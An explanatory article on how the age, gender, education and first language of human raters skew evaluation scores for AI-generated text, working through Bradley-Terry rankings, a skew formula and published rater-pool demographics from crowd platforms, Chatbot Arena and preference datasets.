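# How the age, gender, education and first language of crowd raters affect scores for AI-generated text

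## How ratings become scores, and how a skewed rater pool changes them

In human evaluation of AI-generated text, people read what a language model has written and judge how good it is. Developers and researchers depend on it for summaries, stories, advice and open conversation, which have no answer key. The people who judge are called raters (many papers say "annotators"), and all the raters in one evaluation form its rater pool. The score is usually meant to represent the views of a target population, a different and much larger group such as the future users of a product or the adults of a country.

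A rater pool rarely has the same make-up as the population it is meant to represent. If 80% of the raters are under 35 but only 40% of the users are, the pool is skewed towards younger people by 40 percentage points. A pool can also be skewed by gender, education or first language. Whether the skew harms the score depends on how the evaluator turns ratings into a score and whether the groups judge differently.

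### Rating scales, pairwise comparisons and the people who supply them

On a rating scale, raters give each text a number, and the evaluator averages the numbers for each system. Averaging assumes that a 5 from one rater is equivalent to a 5 from another. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed a typical dataset, released by OpenAI, in which fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A rubric defined some of the numbers. For coherence, a 1 meant that nobody could understand the summary and a 7 meant that it was perfectly clear. The assumption looks doubtful here because most of the raters gave 7s freely and three of them did not.

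In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where a visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two models and votes before the site shows their names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose this format because a consistent grading rubric is hard to maintain across so many people. However, a vote doesn't record how much better the rater thought the winning text was.

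Evaluators find raters in three main places. Crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific offer large numbers of paid workers. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who work for Prolific, used the platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour to compare chatbots. Annotation companies hire labelers on contract for single projects. These pools can be small, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that a few unusual raters then substantially affect the scores, unlike in the large, long-serving pools that score school exams. Public voting sites rely on volunteers. Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million votes. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's volunteers to be mostly hobbyists and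 researchers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With two systems, the share of comparisons that each one wins can serve as the score. With fifty, some systems will have met weaker opponents than others, and raw win rates mislead. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual remedy. It gives every system one strength, written ξ, and ties the strengths to the votes by a formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξA − ξB))

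Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the evaluator may set any one system's strength to zero.

If A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 60 to 40, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. If B beats C by the same margin, A stands 0.811 above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in 69% of comparisons, even though no rater has compared the two. Many leaderboards show strengths on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

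Ties need an extra rule. The simplest rule counts a tie as half a win for each side. Petrova and colleagues instead fit a separate tie parameter, so that win, tie and loss each have a probability.

The basic model doesn't account for who the rater is. It gives each system one strength for everybody, so if two groups disagree, the fitted strength lands somewhere between them, closer to the larger group. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted a single ranking to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages. The ranking gave the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only about a tenth of the votes, partly because Arena deliberately matches models of similar strength. Rankings fitted to one language at a time predicted that language's votes much better, and the researchers conclude that opposing preferences had been cancelling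 out in the single ranking. But they tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, which makes rankings built on few votes look more accurate than they are, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

### When skew changes the score

Take any score that is an average over raters, such as a mean rating or a win rate. Split the raters into groups. The pool's score is each group's mean multiplied by that group's share of the pool, summed over groups. The score that the evaluator wants has the same form, with shares of the target population in place of shares of the pool. Subtracting one from the other gives

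pool score − target score = Σ (pool share − target share) × group mean

where Σ means the sum over all groups. The term in brackets is the skew. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the skews add up to zero, and if every group has the same mean the whole sum is zero too. A pool made up entirely of 25-year-olds gives the right answer if 25-year-olds judge as everyone else does. Skew matters only where the groups also judge differently.

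Suppose instead that raters under 35 prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, while older raters prefer it in 40%. Raters under 35 make up 80% of the pool but only 40% of the target population.

- Pool score for A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
- Target score for A: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%
- Difference by the formula: (0.8 − 0.4) × 60% + (0.2 − 0.6) × 40% = 8 percentage points

A leads B by about 42 Elo points in the rater pool but trails by about 14 in the population, so A wins the evaluation even though the population would have chosen B.

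With only two groups, the formula is the skew of one group times the gap between the two group means, here 0.4 × 20 points. If either is small, the score changes little, even when the other is large. A skew of 10 points with a gap of 10 points moves the score by one point, which matters only when the comparison is close, as it is in the example. A's win rate there is 40% plus 20 points times the young share, so A leads in any pool that is more than half young.

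Collecting more votes from the same skewed pool narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the skew in the score. For a score of 56%, the usual 95% margin is about 3 points with 1,000 independent votes and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

The pool shares in the formula are shares of *ratings*, so if young raters each submit twice as many votes as older ones, a pool with equal numbers of both behaves like one that is two-thirds young. The derivation also assumes that each group's members in the pool judge like those outside it, but a 60-year-old who tests chatbots for fun may not resemble other 60-year-olds. Any such differences add an error equal to the sum, over all groups, of each group's target share times the difference between its mean ratings inside and outside the pool. Post-stratification, which reweights each group's ratings to its share of the target population, removes the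 skew term but not this error.

### Severity and rater-by-system interaction

Groups can judge differently in ways that have very different consequences for a ranking. Severity is a tendency to score everything lower (or, with the sign reversed, higher) than others do. Rater-by-system interaction is a difference in which system a group prefers, beyond any difference in severity. A group's mean score for a system can then be broken into three parts:

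score = quality of the system − severity of the group + interaction of that group with that system

Subtracting a group's score for B from its score for A cancels the group's severity, which is the same in both scores, but leaves the interaction.

Suppose two systems each write as well in German as in English, but the German-language raters are more severe and score everything one point lower.

| | System A | System B | A minus B |
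|---|---|---|---|
| English-language raters | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| German-language raters | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The raters in each row scored both systems, and A leads by one point in every row. Changing the mix of raters therefore moves both averages by the same amount and leaves A's one-point lead unchanged. The scores are 5.8 and 4.8 with 80% English-language raters, and 5.4 and 4.4 with 40%.

The two scores in a column, however, can't be compared directly, because different people produced them. System A seems to write worse German than English, though by assumption it doesn't. An evaluator who had only A's German scores and B's English scores would report a tie at 5. Rater severity cancels out when the same raters judge every system, but not when different people judge different languages.

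In an example of interaction, the two age groups are equally severe (both give an average of 5) but want different things.

| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters under 35 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Raters 35 and over | 4 | 6 | −2 |

A scores 5.6 and B 4.4 when 80% of the pool is young, but A scores 4.8 and B 5.2 when 40% is young. The winner changes even though every rater judged both systems. If the rows of the table were two languages instead of two age groups, comparing A with B within each language would remove differences in rater severity, but A would still lead by 2 points in one language and trail by 2 in the other. If A trails in German, the table can't show whether it writes poor German or German speakers dislike its style. This problem is called confounding, where two possible causes vary together.

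Pairwise comparison removes the effect of rater severity, because a harsh rater who dislikes both answers still has to pick one or call a tie. Petrova and colleagues' model therefore has no severity term. It gives each system a baseline strength, then adjusts it using interactions with the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. But strengths are only relative to the other systems in the same comparison, so votes between German answers and votes between English answers cannot establish whether a system writes German as well as it writes English.

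Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated the quality of each of the OpenAI summaries, along with each rater's severity and use of the scale. On raw averages, the T5 model led the other AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written reference summaries. They attribute the change to harsh or lenient raters having scored some systems more than others. That explanation is incomplete, because most raters scored all 19 versions of each article they worked on, so the effect of severity should largely cancel. Uneven coverage, raters who kept to the middle of the scale, and the decision to fit a separate statistical model for each system may all have contributed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of adjustment can change how systems rank, but not how much of the change was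 due to severity.

The evidence for interaction is clearer. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and three AI models imitated passages by 50 well-known authors. Judges compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from a prompt with sample passages, panels of expert judges (the same writers, who never judged their own work) preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs. Panels of lay judges, college-educated people from Prolific, preferred it in only 44.0%, so they favoured the AI text overall. At these rates, the human writers would win overall only if experts made more than about 16% of the judgements.

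Chakrabarty and Dhillon then further trained (fine-tuned) one of the models on each author's complete books. After this, the experts preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%. Any mixture of the two groups would give a score between those figures, so the make-up of the pool could no longer change the winner. Even with the same raters and task, a skew that decides one comparison can make little difference to another.

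*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analysed a larger version of the experiment, with 516 general readers. It tested directly whether trained writers and general readers differed in their preference for AI text, using individual judgments instead of majority verdicts. The groups differed strongly on prompted text and still differed after fine-tuning, when the estimated chance of choosing the AI text for writing quality was 58% among trained writers and 70% among general readers. By the two-group formula, a 20-point error in the share of trained writers would shift the combined score for fine-tuned text by 2.4 points.

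*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that some studies of AI stories find that lay readers often prefer the machine's text, while others find that expert judges consistently favour the human one. The paper explains this by treating each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of the text's features, so readers who agree entirely on the features of two texts can still rank them in opposite orders. One cluster, made up largely of lay readers, puts its weight on readability and rich language.

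### Differences in skill

Groups of raters can disagree because they differ in skill as well as taste. Some raters notice factual errors that others miss, and some recognise machine-written prose at a glance.

Chiang and colleagues found signs of this when they asked graduate students to re-judge a sample of Arena votes, using a search engine to check facts. Arena's users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81.2% of the sampled comparisons, while the two students who re-judged them preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. The users also agreed with the students somewhat less often than the students agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this difference to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

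Missed errors can shrink the more accurate system's lead or reverse it. Suppose system A writes accurately and each of system B's texts contains one error. Raters who see the error vote for A, and those who miss it choose at random. A group that catches 80% of the errors gives A 90% of its votes, and a group that catches 40% gives A 70%. A wins with any mix of these two groups, but the mix changes its margin. Now suppose B writes more smoothly, and everyone who misses the error votes for B. The groups then give A 80% and 40% of their votes, so the winner depends on the mix of raters, as it did with taste. An evaluator could not tell from the votes alone whether the groups differed in taste or in how many errors they caught.

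People vary widely in how well they recognise machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave annotators 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Five annotators who often used language models for writing detected 92.7% of the AI articles on average. The other four, who did not, detected 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles. This is close to guessing, yet they reported high confidence. All nine were native English speakers, so first language does not explain the gap. Nine people are too few to estimate how common either level of skill is in a crowd.

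Recognizing text as AI-generated seems to influence readers' preferences. In the experiment on imitated authors, trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted AI passage the more confidently an automatic detector identified it as machine-made. General readers' choices did not show this pattern. Fine-tuning made the passages almost undetectable, and trained writers were then more willing to choose them. The apparent difference in literary taste may therefore partly reflect how quickly readers spot clichés, although cliché density statistically accounted for only about 16% of the link between detectability and the trained writers' choices.

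Whose ratings should count depends on what the score is for. An evaluator measuring factual accuracy wants raters who catch errors, whatever their share of the population. But if the score is meant to predict which text users will choose, it should reflect what those users miss.

A statistical model can easily confuse the two. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying the gap in strength by an ability value for each rater. With the earlier gap of 0.405, an ability of 1 gives A a 60% chance, an ability of 0.5 gives 55%, and an ability of 0 gives 50%. A negative value means the rater tends to prefer the weaker system, and Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding such raters. But the method measures ability as agreement with the overall ranking. In the pool that is 80% young, A ranks first, so the older raters, who prefer B in 60% of comparisons,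 would get an ability of about −1. Excluding them would raise A's score from 56% to 60%, although the population's figure is 48%.

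## Comparing the rater pool with the people the result is about

To measure how skewed a rater pool is, an evaluator first has to decide whose judgment the score should represent, and then compare the raters with that population by age, gender, education, country and first language.

### Naming the target population

A product's users can be very different from the general public. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) chose a different target population for each half of their project. To measure how much people's preferences vary, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region. For Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons for training chatbots, they wanted annotators who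 resembled each country's users of generative AI. If those users are younger than the public, a pool with the right ages for the dataset would be too young for the survey.

The 15,000 people recruited through YouGov took the survey. The dataset came from 3,603 annotators hired by a data-labeling company, who matched their target much less closely than the survey respondents did. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, mistakenly describes the dataset's participants as the YouGov group.

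An evaluator also has to choose whether to count users or prompts. If a tenth of a product's users write half of its prompts, that group makes up 10% of the total by the first count and 50% by the second. Counting users suits a claim about what most users prefer, while counting prompts is better for predicting how often an answer will please the person who asked for it.

The reader of an evaluation may be interested in a different group of people from the one its designers had in mind. For example, a company choosing a chatbot for its Brazilian customers should compare the raters with those customers, even if the designers wanted a pool that matched American adults.

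### Filling in the table

*Mintaka* (2022) gives enough detail for a worked example. Its researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to write questions for a question-answering dataset, then invited them to take a demographic survey, which 400 (78%) completed. These workers did not rate AI text, but many evaluators have hired raters from the same platform.

The table compares the raters with the US population. The education target is the Census Bureau estimate that *Mintaka* quotes, and the age and gender targets are approximate shares of adults in the 2020 census.

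| | MTurk workers | US population | Skew (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 2% | 12% | −10 |
| Aged 25–44 | 72% | 34% | +38 |
| Aged 45 and over | 26% | 54% | −28 |
| Men | 58% | 49% | +9 |
| Women | 42% | 51% | −9 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 61% | 32% | +29 |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 68% | −29 |

Rows for country and first language would take the same form. By the two-group formula, a 10-point difference between the judgments of people with and without degrees would change this pool's score by 2.9 points, while the same difference between men and women would change it by 0.9. An evaluator using this pool should look into education and age before gender.

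The categories have to match for the raters and the population. The Census Bureau usually reports degrees for people aged 25 and over, whereas the MTurk figure covers all the workers. This difference hardly matters here, because only 2% of the workers were under 25, but it would matter in a pool with many students.

A table comparing raters with the population needs a separate row for missing answers. In Community Alignment, the published age groups for French annotators add up to only 88%. Those aged 55 and over make up 7.7%, but their share would be 19.5% if everyone with a missing age belonged to that group.

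The pool column should show shares of ratings rather than shares of people. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so counting each person once would understate the busiest annotator's influence almost tenfold relative to the median annotator's. Separate rows for age and gender can also hide a missing group, because a pool that is half women and half over 45 might contain no women over 45.

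The platform can supply some of the information about raters. *SCOOTER* (2025), which used Prolific workers to judge images, lists what researchers could export about them as of June 2025: sex, age, ethnicity, country of birth and residence, nationality, fluent languages, student status and employment. Education and first language are not on the list, so an evaluator should plan to ask raters about both.

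Asking raters their gender also has advantages over relying on platform records. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) compared the gender that 1,047 Prolific participants stated with Prolific's records and found only 34 differences. In 24 of these cases, the participant had chosen a category other than male or female, which the record did not show. In the other 10, the participant had stated the opposite sex to the one on record. So few differences would barely affect a comparison of men with women, but a study that used only the records would have missed the 24 people who chose another category.

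### Workers on MTurk and Prolific

Most published figures on MTurk workers date from before 2025 and are now out of date. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) cites earlier studies in which the vast majority of workers were American or Indian, probably because MTurk paid people in most other countries only in Amazon gift cards. The American workers were better educated and slightly younger than the US population, but had lower incomes.

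Researchers' filters can change the makeup of the rater pool. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) covers 564 American workers from the winter of 2019–20, all with Amazon's "Master" status and at least 1,000 approved tasks. About 74% were between 31 and 55, and only 3% were between 18 and 25. Slightly more than half were men, and 84% had some undergraduate or postgraduate training. Selecting experienced workers may well have raised the average age, so these figures do not describe the workers an evaluator would get without these filters.

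*Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) compared 113 workers from Prolific with 102 from MTurk. The mean age was 37 in the Prolific group and 33 in the MTurk group. About 35% of the Prolific group had a bachelor's degree, compared with half of the MTurk group.

More recent Prolific pools vary considerably, so readers can infer little about raters' ages from the use of Prolific alone. The raters in *SCOOTER* were disproportionately young and included many South Africans. The 1,060 participants in *A Cracked Mirror* had a mean age of 45, and 55% were women.

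The raters in Haverals and Martin's *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026) varied widely in age but little in education or primary language. Haverals and Martin asked 556 people from Prolific which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4. They call the pool "demographically diverse", and ages ranged from 18 to 78, but 98.2% of the raters had a degree and 99.3% gave English as their primary language. Only ten people had no degree and only four had another primary language, too few to show whether either group judges differently.

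The effect of the education skew depends on which finding one wants to generalise. When the passages carried no author labels, raters chose GPT-4's version in 55.3% of comparisons. Among US adults, for example, about 32% have a degree. If those without a degree chose GPT-4's version only 47% of the time, US adults overall would be evenly split. A difference of that size between educational groups is quite possible, so the preference for GPT-4's version might not hold outside the pool.

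The main finding depends less on who was in the rater pool. Raters chose GPT-4's passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was falsely labeled as human-written than when it was labeled correctly. Haverals and Martin assigned raters to the labels at random, so differences in education are unlikely to have produced the effect within the pool. For the average effect among US adults to be zero, people without a degree would have to choose the passage about 7 points more often when it was labeled as AI-written. The labels could easily affect them less than they affect graduates, but a reversal seems unlikely.

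### Labelers, volunteers and preference datasets

AI developers use human choices to train models as well as to score them, and some have published details of the people who made them. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes those for its chatbot Sparrow. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes volunteers who wrote and ranked answers for an open-source chatbot, and *Beemo* (2024) describes experts who edited machine-written text.

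The table lists these four older pools alongside newer ones. For Community Alignment, the education column counts everyone who had completed post-secondary education, which may include qualifications below a bachelor's degree.

| Pool | Age | Men | Degree | Country or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 (19 survey replies) | 74% under 35 | 50% | 89% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
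| Sparrow, 2022 | 48% under 35 | 45% | 100% | UK residents, all with English as first language |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 (270 survey replies) | Median 26 | 89% | Varied | Messages mostly in English and Spanish |
| *Beemo*, 2024 (17 survey replies) | 53% under 30 | 30% | 100% | All native English speakers, a quarter with another native language too |
| Community Alignment, US, 2025 (672 people) | 42% under 35 | 55% | 77% | Native English speakers |
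| Community Alignment, India, 2025 (1,192 people) | 74% under 35 | 69% | 82% | Worked in Hindi or English, whichever was stronger |
| Haverals and Martin, 2026 (556 people) | Mean 41 | — | 98% | 99% with English as primary language |

Rater pools differ greatly in age and gender, but nearly all are highly educated. The exception is OpenAssistant, whose volunteers reported a wide range of education levels. When a published evaluation doesn't describe its paid raters, a reader can reasonably guess that they were better educated than the public, but has no similar basis for guessing their gender.

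Several of these figures are rough. OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT was voluntary, and each 22% in the table represents about four people. The OpenAssistant team announced its survey on the chat platform Discord, where active contributors were more likely to see it and reply. A few of those contributors had produced a large part of the dataset, so the survey's figure of 89% men describes the respondents, not the share of the work that men did.

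A company's pool can also change quickly, so a description of one project's labelers is a poor guide to the next project's. OpenAI surveyed 21 of its labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They were 62% women and most often White and American. Two years later, about half of the InstructGPT labelers who replied to a survey were Southeast Asian.

Setting demographic targets does not guarantee that the rater pool will match them. Zhang and colleagues gave their labeling company target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and often needed help by video call. A second round of recruitment focused on groups the first had missed. Zhang and colleagues then selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the targets.

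Selecting the subset cut the share of men among Indian annotators to 54%. Among Americans, the share with completed post-secondary education stayed at about 77%, because the selection ignored education. A sample described as "balanced" may therefore be balanced on only some traits. Crowd workers tend to be well educated, and all the annotators needed some English to follow the instructions. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

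For some recent models, this comparison isn't possible because the developer hasn't published the raters' demographics. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) compares Anthropic's disclosures over time. The company's 2022 labelers all lived in the United States, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that outside platforms hire and manage its data workers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* adds that many preference judgments come from very small pools, sometimes within the developer's own organization.

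### Voting sites and the language of prompts

Arena's released votes record the language of the conversation but not the voter's age, gender, education or first language, so Chiang and colleagues could only guess who the voters were.

Mass voting can include collecting information about the voters. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024) reports on two million votes about image generators. The researchers got each voter's location from the system that distributed the task, and asked for age and gender. These data showed that the voters were fairly young and that Africa was over-represented.

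Without such details, analysts use the language people type in instead. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats from 2023. English made up 76.3% of the sample but is the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. For Chinese, the figures were 1.8% and 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

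Zahra and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that Arena ranks what "English-speaking early adopters prefer". LMSYS-Chat-1M records chats rather than votes, so it cannot show who decided the rankings, and nothing in it identifies early adopters. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of internet users. A person who holds fifty conversations is counted fifty times in the first and once in the second.

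The numbers also have smaller problems. Zahra and colleagues call their sample stratified, meaning they divided the log into groups before drawing from it, but they do not say what the groups were. They credit the internet figures to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but the only source for such figures in their reference list is the website Internet World Stats. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. The log almost certainly contains far more English than internet users as a whole would produce, but how much more is uncertain, both in the log and among the votes.

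Even a perfect count of prompt languages would reveal little about people's first languages. At least 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, but about 44% of the labelers who answered the survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and most people in both countries grow up speaking a language other than English. Nationality is only a rough guide to first language, but inferring the labelers' first languages from the language of the text would have counted nearly all of them as native English speakers.

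Community Alignment's French, Italian and Brazilian annotators were native speakers of the languages they worked in, but they all knew some English. Zhang and colleagues caution that the annotators' preferences may not represent those of people who speak no English. Someone who votes on a French answer may read English chatbot prose every day. Evaluators can learn raters' first languages and the other languages they use only by asking.

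### When the pool should not represent the public

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that the annotators who label a preference dataset should reflect the diversity of the target population, because judgments of what is better or more helpful are subjective. This argument is persuasive for scores meant to summarize people's preferences, but accuracy scores need raters who catch errors.

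Suppose a chatbot explains whether two medicines are safe to take together. Doctors or pharmacists should judge whether the explanation is correct, because a sample of the public, even one that matched the census, would mostly judge whether it sounded convincing. But to find out whether patients can understand the explanation, the evaluator needs patients, including those who left school early, because doctors already know what it means. An evaluator who cares about both correctness and comprehension should report two scores, since an average could hide a fluent but dangerous answer.

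The instructions to raters often show which kind of pool an evaluation needs. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to rely only on their own opinions, so the annotators were a sample of the people whose opinions mattered. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT labelers detailed guidance on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and selected them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. It aimed for about 75% agreement on ranking answers and on flagging sensitive text. Selecting for agreement makes sense if the researchers' standard defines a good answer, but it also removes many of the people who would have disagreed, so the remaining labelers are a poor sample of public taste.

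The rest of the demographic table still matters when raters are chosen for a skill. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor looked for annotators with a bachelor's degree and either coding experience or strong technological literacy, so the surplus of graduates is intentional. But the researchers also wanted a range of computer-use habits, and 80% of the annotators came from India and Nigeria. If habits affect the ratings, the mix of countries matters too.

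The target population for expert raters is usually their profession. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), researchers recruited 35 people with teaching experience from Prolific to compare human and AI tutors. They began with 21, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over to improve the balance. The final pool had 14 men and a median age of 34. If the 14 include all seven added men, only seven of the other 28 raters were men. Judging whether the additions brought the pool closer to its target would require comparing it with working teachers, not the general public.

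That study required teaching experience, whereas Haverals and Martin's raters were highly educated but had not been tested for literary skill. Most had never come across the Queneau book the passages came from. A degree alone does not make someone an expert on the text being rated, so an evaluator cannot defend a pool as expert just because it happens to over-represent graduates.

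## What age, gender and education do to ratings

Of the three traits, age has the strongest evidence of affecting how people rank AI systems. Studies of gender and education have mostly used text that people wrote, such as emails and tweets, so their findings may not apply to AI text.

### Age and the ranking of chatbots

The main evidence on age comes from HUMAINE, an evaluation of 28 language models that Petrova and colleagues ran with 23,404 people from Prolific. Each participant chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or called a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

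Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 overlapping groups. Six were age groups (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over, in both the United States and Britain), eight were ethnic groups and eight were political groups. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Because one person could belong to several groups, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics.

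A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better as raters' age rose and led among older people in both countries.

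Chance probably accounts for part of these shifts, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a few votes could reorder them. But chance also affects the ethnic and political rankings, which moved only about half as much despite resting on similar numbers of comparisons. The size of a shift in rank also doesn't indicate how many votes changed, since a model can fall three places among close competitors by losing only a few more comparisons.

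Older participants called more ties. When choosing an overall winner, people aged 18–34 called a tie 9.7% of the time, and those aged 55 and over did so 12.5% of the time. Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, but it would hardly change a score. If a model wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner, and a tie counts as half a win, its score is 59.0% at the lower tie rate and 58.8% at the higher one. The rise was larger in percentage points when participants judged how well the models had done the task, from 32% to 39%. On communication style, every age group called ties 17–20% of the time.

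Participants chose their own topics, so age groups may have scored models differently partly because they talked about different things. Health was the most common subject (12.9% of conversations), followed by sports and technology. If older people asked more about health, a model that answered medical questions well would score better with them even if every age group had the same taste. Letting participants choose topics suits a developer who wants to know how satisfied each age group would be with a product, but a researcher studying taste would need to give every age group the same prompts.

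Petrova and colleagues call age the main source of disagreement, but they found only that it mattered more than ethnicity and politics. They left gender and education for future work. They work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and would benefit if AI developers wanted more demographically balanced samples. They have released their data and code, so other researchers can check the result.

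### Gender and level of education

Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested all three traits at once in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations of human-written texts by 1,484 Prolific workers, whose mix of sex, age and race matched the US population. On scales from 1 to 5, 262 workers rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and another 506 rated how polite work emails were. The other workers answered reading-comprehension questions or rewrote emails to make them more polite.

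Gender made little difference to the ratings. Women rated the same email 0.04 points less polite than men did. People with a college or graduate degree rated emails about 0.14 points less polite than people whose education ended at high school. Neither gender nor education made a reliable difference to offensiveness ratings. Graduates were overrepresented by 29 percentage points in the pool of MTurk workers described earlier. With a gap of 0.14 points, that would lower the average politeness score by only 0.04 points.

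People with graduate degrees did better on the reading task than people with a high-school education. Pei and Jurgens scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it overlapped with the reference answer, and the graduate-degree group scored 0.06 higher. Highly educated raters might therefore be slightly more accurate at checking a summary against its source.

The age differences were larger but are less certain than they look. Every older group rated the emails more polite than people aged 18–25 did, by 0.08 to 0.31 points. However, Pei and Jurgens's analysis accounts for differences between texts but not between individual raters, each of whom gave about 50 ratings. A few unusually generous raters could therefore raise the scores for their whole age group. This may well have happened, because raters aged 25–29 scored the emails 0.21 points higher than raters aged 30–34, and it is hard to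 see why people so close in age would differ that much.

Even if they are accurate, these are differences in severity, so they don't reveal whether older and younger people would prefer different chatbots.

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. Raters had labeled emotions in news headlines, the similarity of word pairs, the sentiment of tweets and blog posts, and how certain a writer seemed that a statement was true. Biester and colleagues randomly split the raters into two groups up to 10,000 times and counted how often the groups differed as much as men and women had. Splitting by rater kept each person's ratings together, which avoids the weakness in the POPQUORN analysis.

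The only clear difference between men and women was in the sentiment data, where men chose the intermediate labels ("somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative") more often. The result for headlines means little, because only three men and three women had labeled them. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the widest possible gap would have a one-in-ten chance of arising at random. The other datasets each had more than 350 raters. For the word pairs, the original researchers had included many associations typical of men or of women, which should have made a gender difference easier to find.

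Gender had no significant effect even when raters were judging sexism, and neither did age. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labeled as sexist or not. The statistical model allowed for differences between tweets and between individual raters. Raters with only a high-school education had 37% lower odds of labeling a tweet sexist than raters with a bachelor's degree, but raters with bachelor's and master's degrees did not differ.

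Direct evidence on AI text is scarce. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared participants' ratings of answers from chatbots and from human therapists. Participants rated the chatbots' answers higher. Their age, gender and education did not significantly predict their ratings, but their own experience of therapy did. People who had been in therapy for less than a year gave lower ratings to AI answers, except those from Gemini, so experience of therapy affected which chatbot people preferred as well as how severely they rated.

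The table separates the results for AI text from those for human text.

| Study | Text rated | Age | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | AI conversations | Ranks shifted by 2.8 places on average | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* | AI and human answers | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
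| Pei and Jurgens, politeness | Human emails | Ages 18–25 gave the lowest ratings | Women 0.04 points lower | People with degrees about 0.14 points lower |
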